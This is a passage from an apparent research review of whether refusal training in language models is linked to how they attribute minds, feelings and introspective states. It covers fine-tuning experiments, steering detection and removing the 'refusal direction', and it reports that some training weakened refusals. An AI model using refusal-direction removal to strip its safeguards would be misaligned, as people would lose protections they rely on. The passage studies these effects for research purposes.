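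Ishikawa and colleagues used a design that better isolates the effect of the training content. They trained five small models, including Gemma 2 2B, to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and trained matching copies with the reward reversed. They repeated this with five random seeds per model, using the same seed for both copies in a pair. Subtracting one copy's score from the other's removes the damage that any extra training does. The models trained to express feelings were less sycophantic but also less truthful. Ishikawa and colleagues did not test refusal or the attribution of minds to animals, but the same design could include both.

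*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closer to testing the role of denial. The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models on about 1,000 pairs of answers, rewarding them for affirming internal states instead of denying them. Most of the models then correctly detected steering more often, with few false claims. Training for an emotional style sharply raised false claims, and training for cautious wording had no effect, so the content of the denials mattered, not just their tone. The paper also describes Rivera and Africa's finding that training models to detect steering weakened their refusals. This would be expected if refusal and self-report were linked, although other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

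### Which of the four claims holds

The evidence from Kim and colleagues bears differently on each of the four claims that researchers make when they call two concepts entangled:

- Geometric similarity: in Llama-3-8B, the safety and mind-attribution directions point moderately away from each other, and more so after tuning. Whether the change is unusual remains uncertain without more comparison concepts.
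- Co-occurrence: the harmful requests and the questions about minds have almost no topics in common. They do share a contrast between affirming and denying, and the subject-matched control makes it unlikely that this explains the whole shift.
- Functional link: removing the refusal direction raised mind attribution in all three models. This makes a link from refusal to mind attribution plausible, but random directions and unrelated questions could still show that the effect is general.
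- Entanglement by training: the link may have become stronger during instruction tuning, but no experiment has measured it before and after. Nor has any experiment separated safety training from the rest.

Researchers could settle the functional link with the existing models by adding the missing controls and testing whether steering towards consciousness reduces refusals. To test the role of training, they could train four versions of one base model on the same general instructions. The first would learn only from these instructions, the second would also learn to refuse harmful requests, the third would also learn to deny having an inner life, and the fourth would learn both. Each version would need several seeds and the same total amount of training. Ishikawa and colleagues completed 50 training runs on consumer graphics cards, so this experiment is affordable with small models.

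If refusal training alone lowered the ratings of animals and objects, and removing the refusal direction restored them, Kim and colleagues would be right that safety training has this side effect. If only the training on denials lowered the ratings, the models would have learned the suppression directly and generalised it from themselves to other things. Refusal training might also have little effect by itself but strengthen the effect of the denials, perhaps because both kinds of answer begin with similar words. The ratings would then fall by more in the version trained on both than the sum of the two separate effects.
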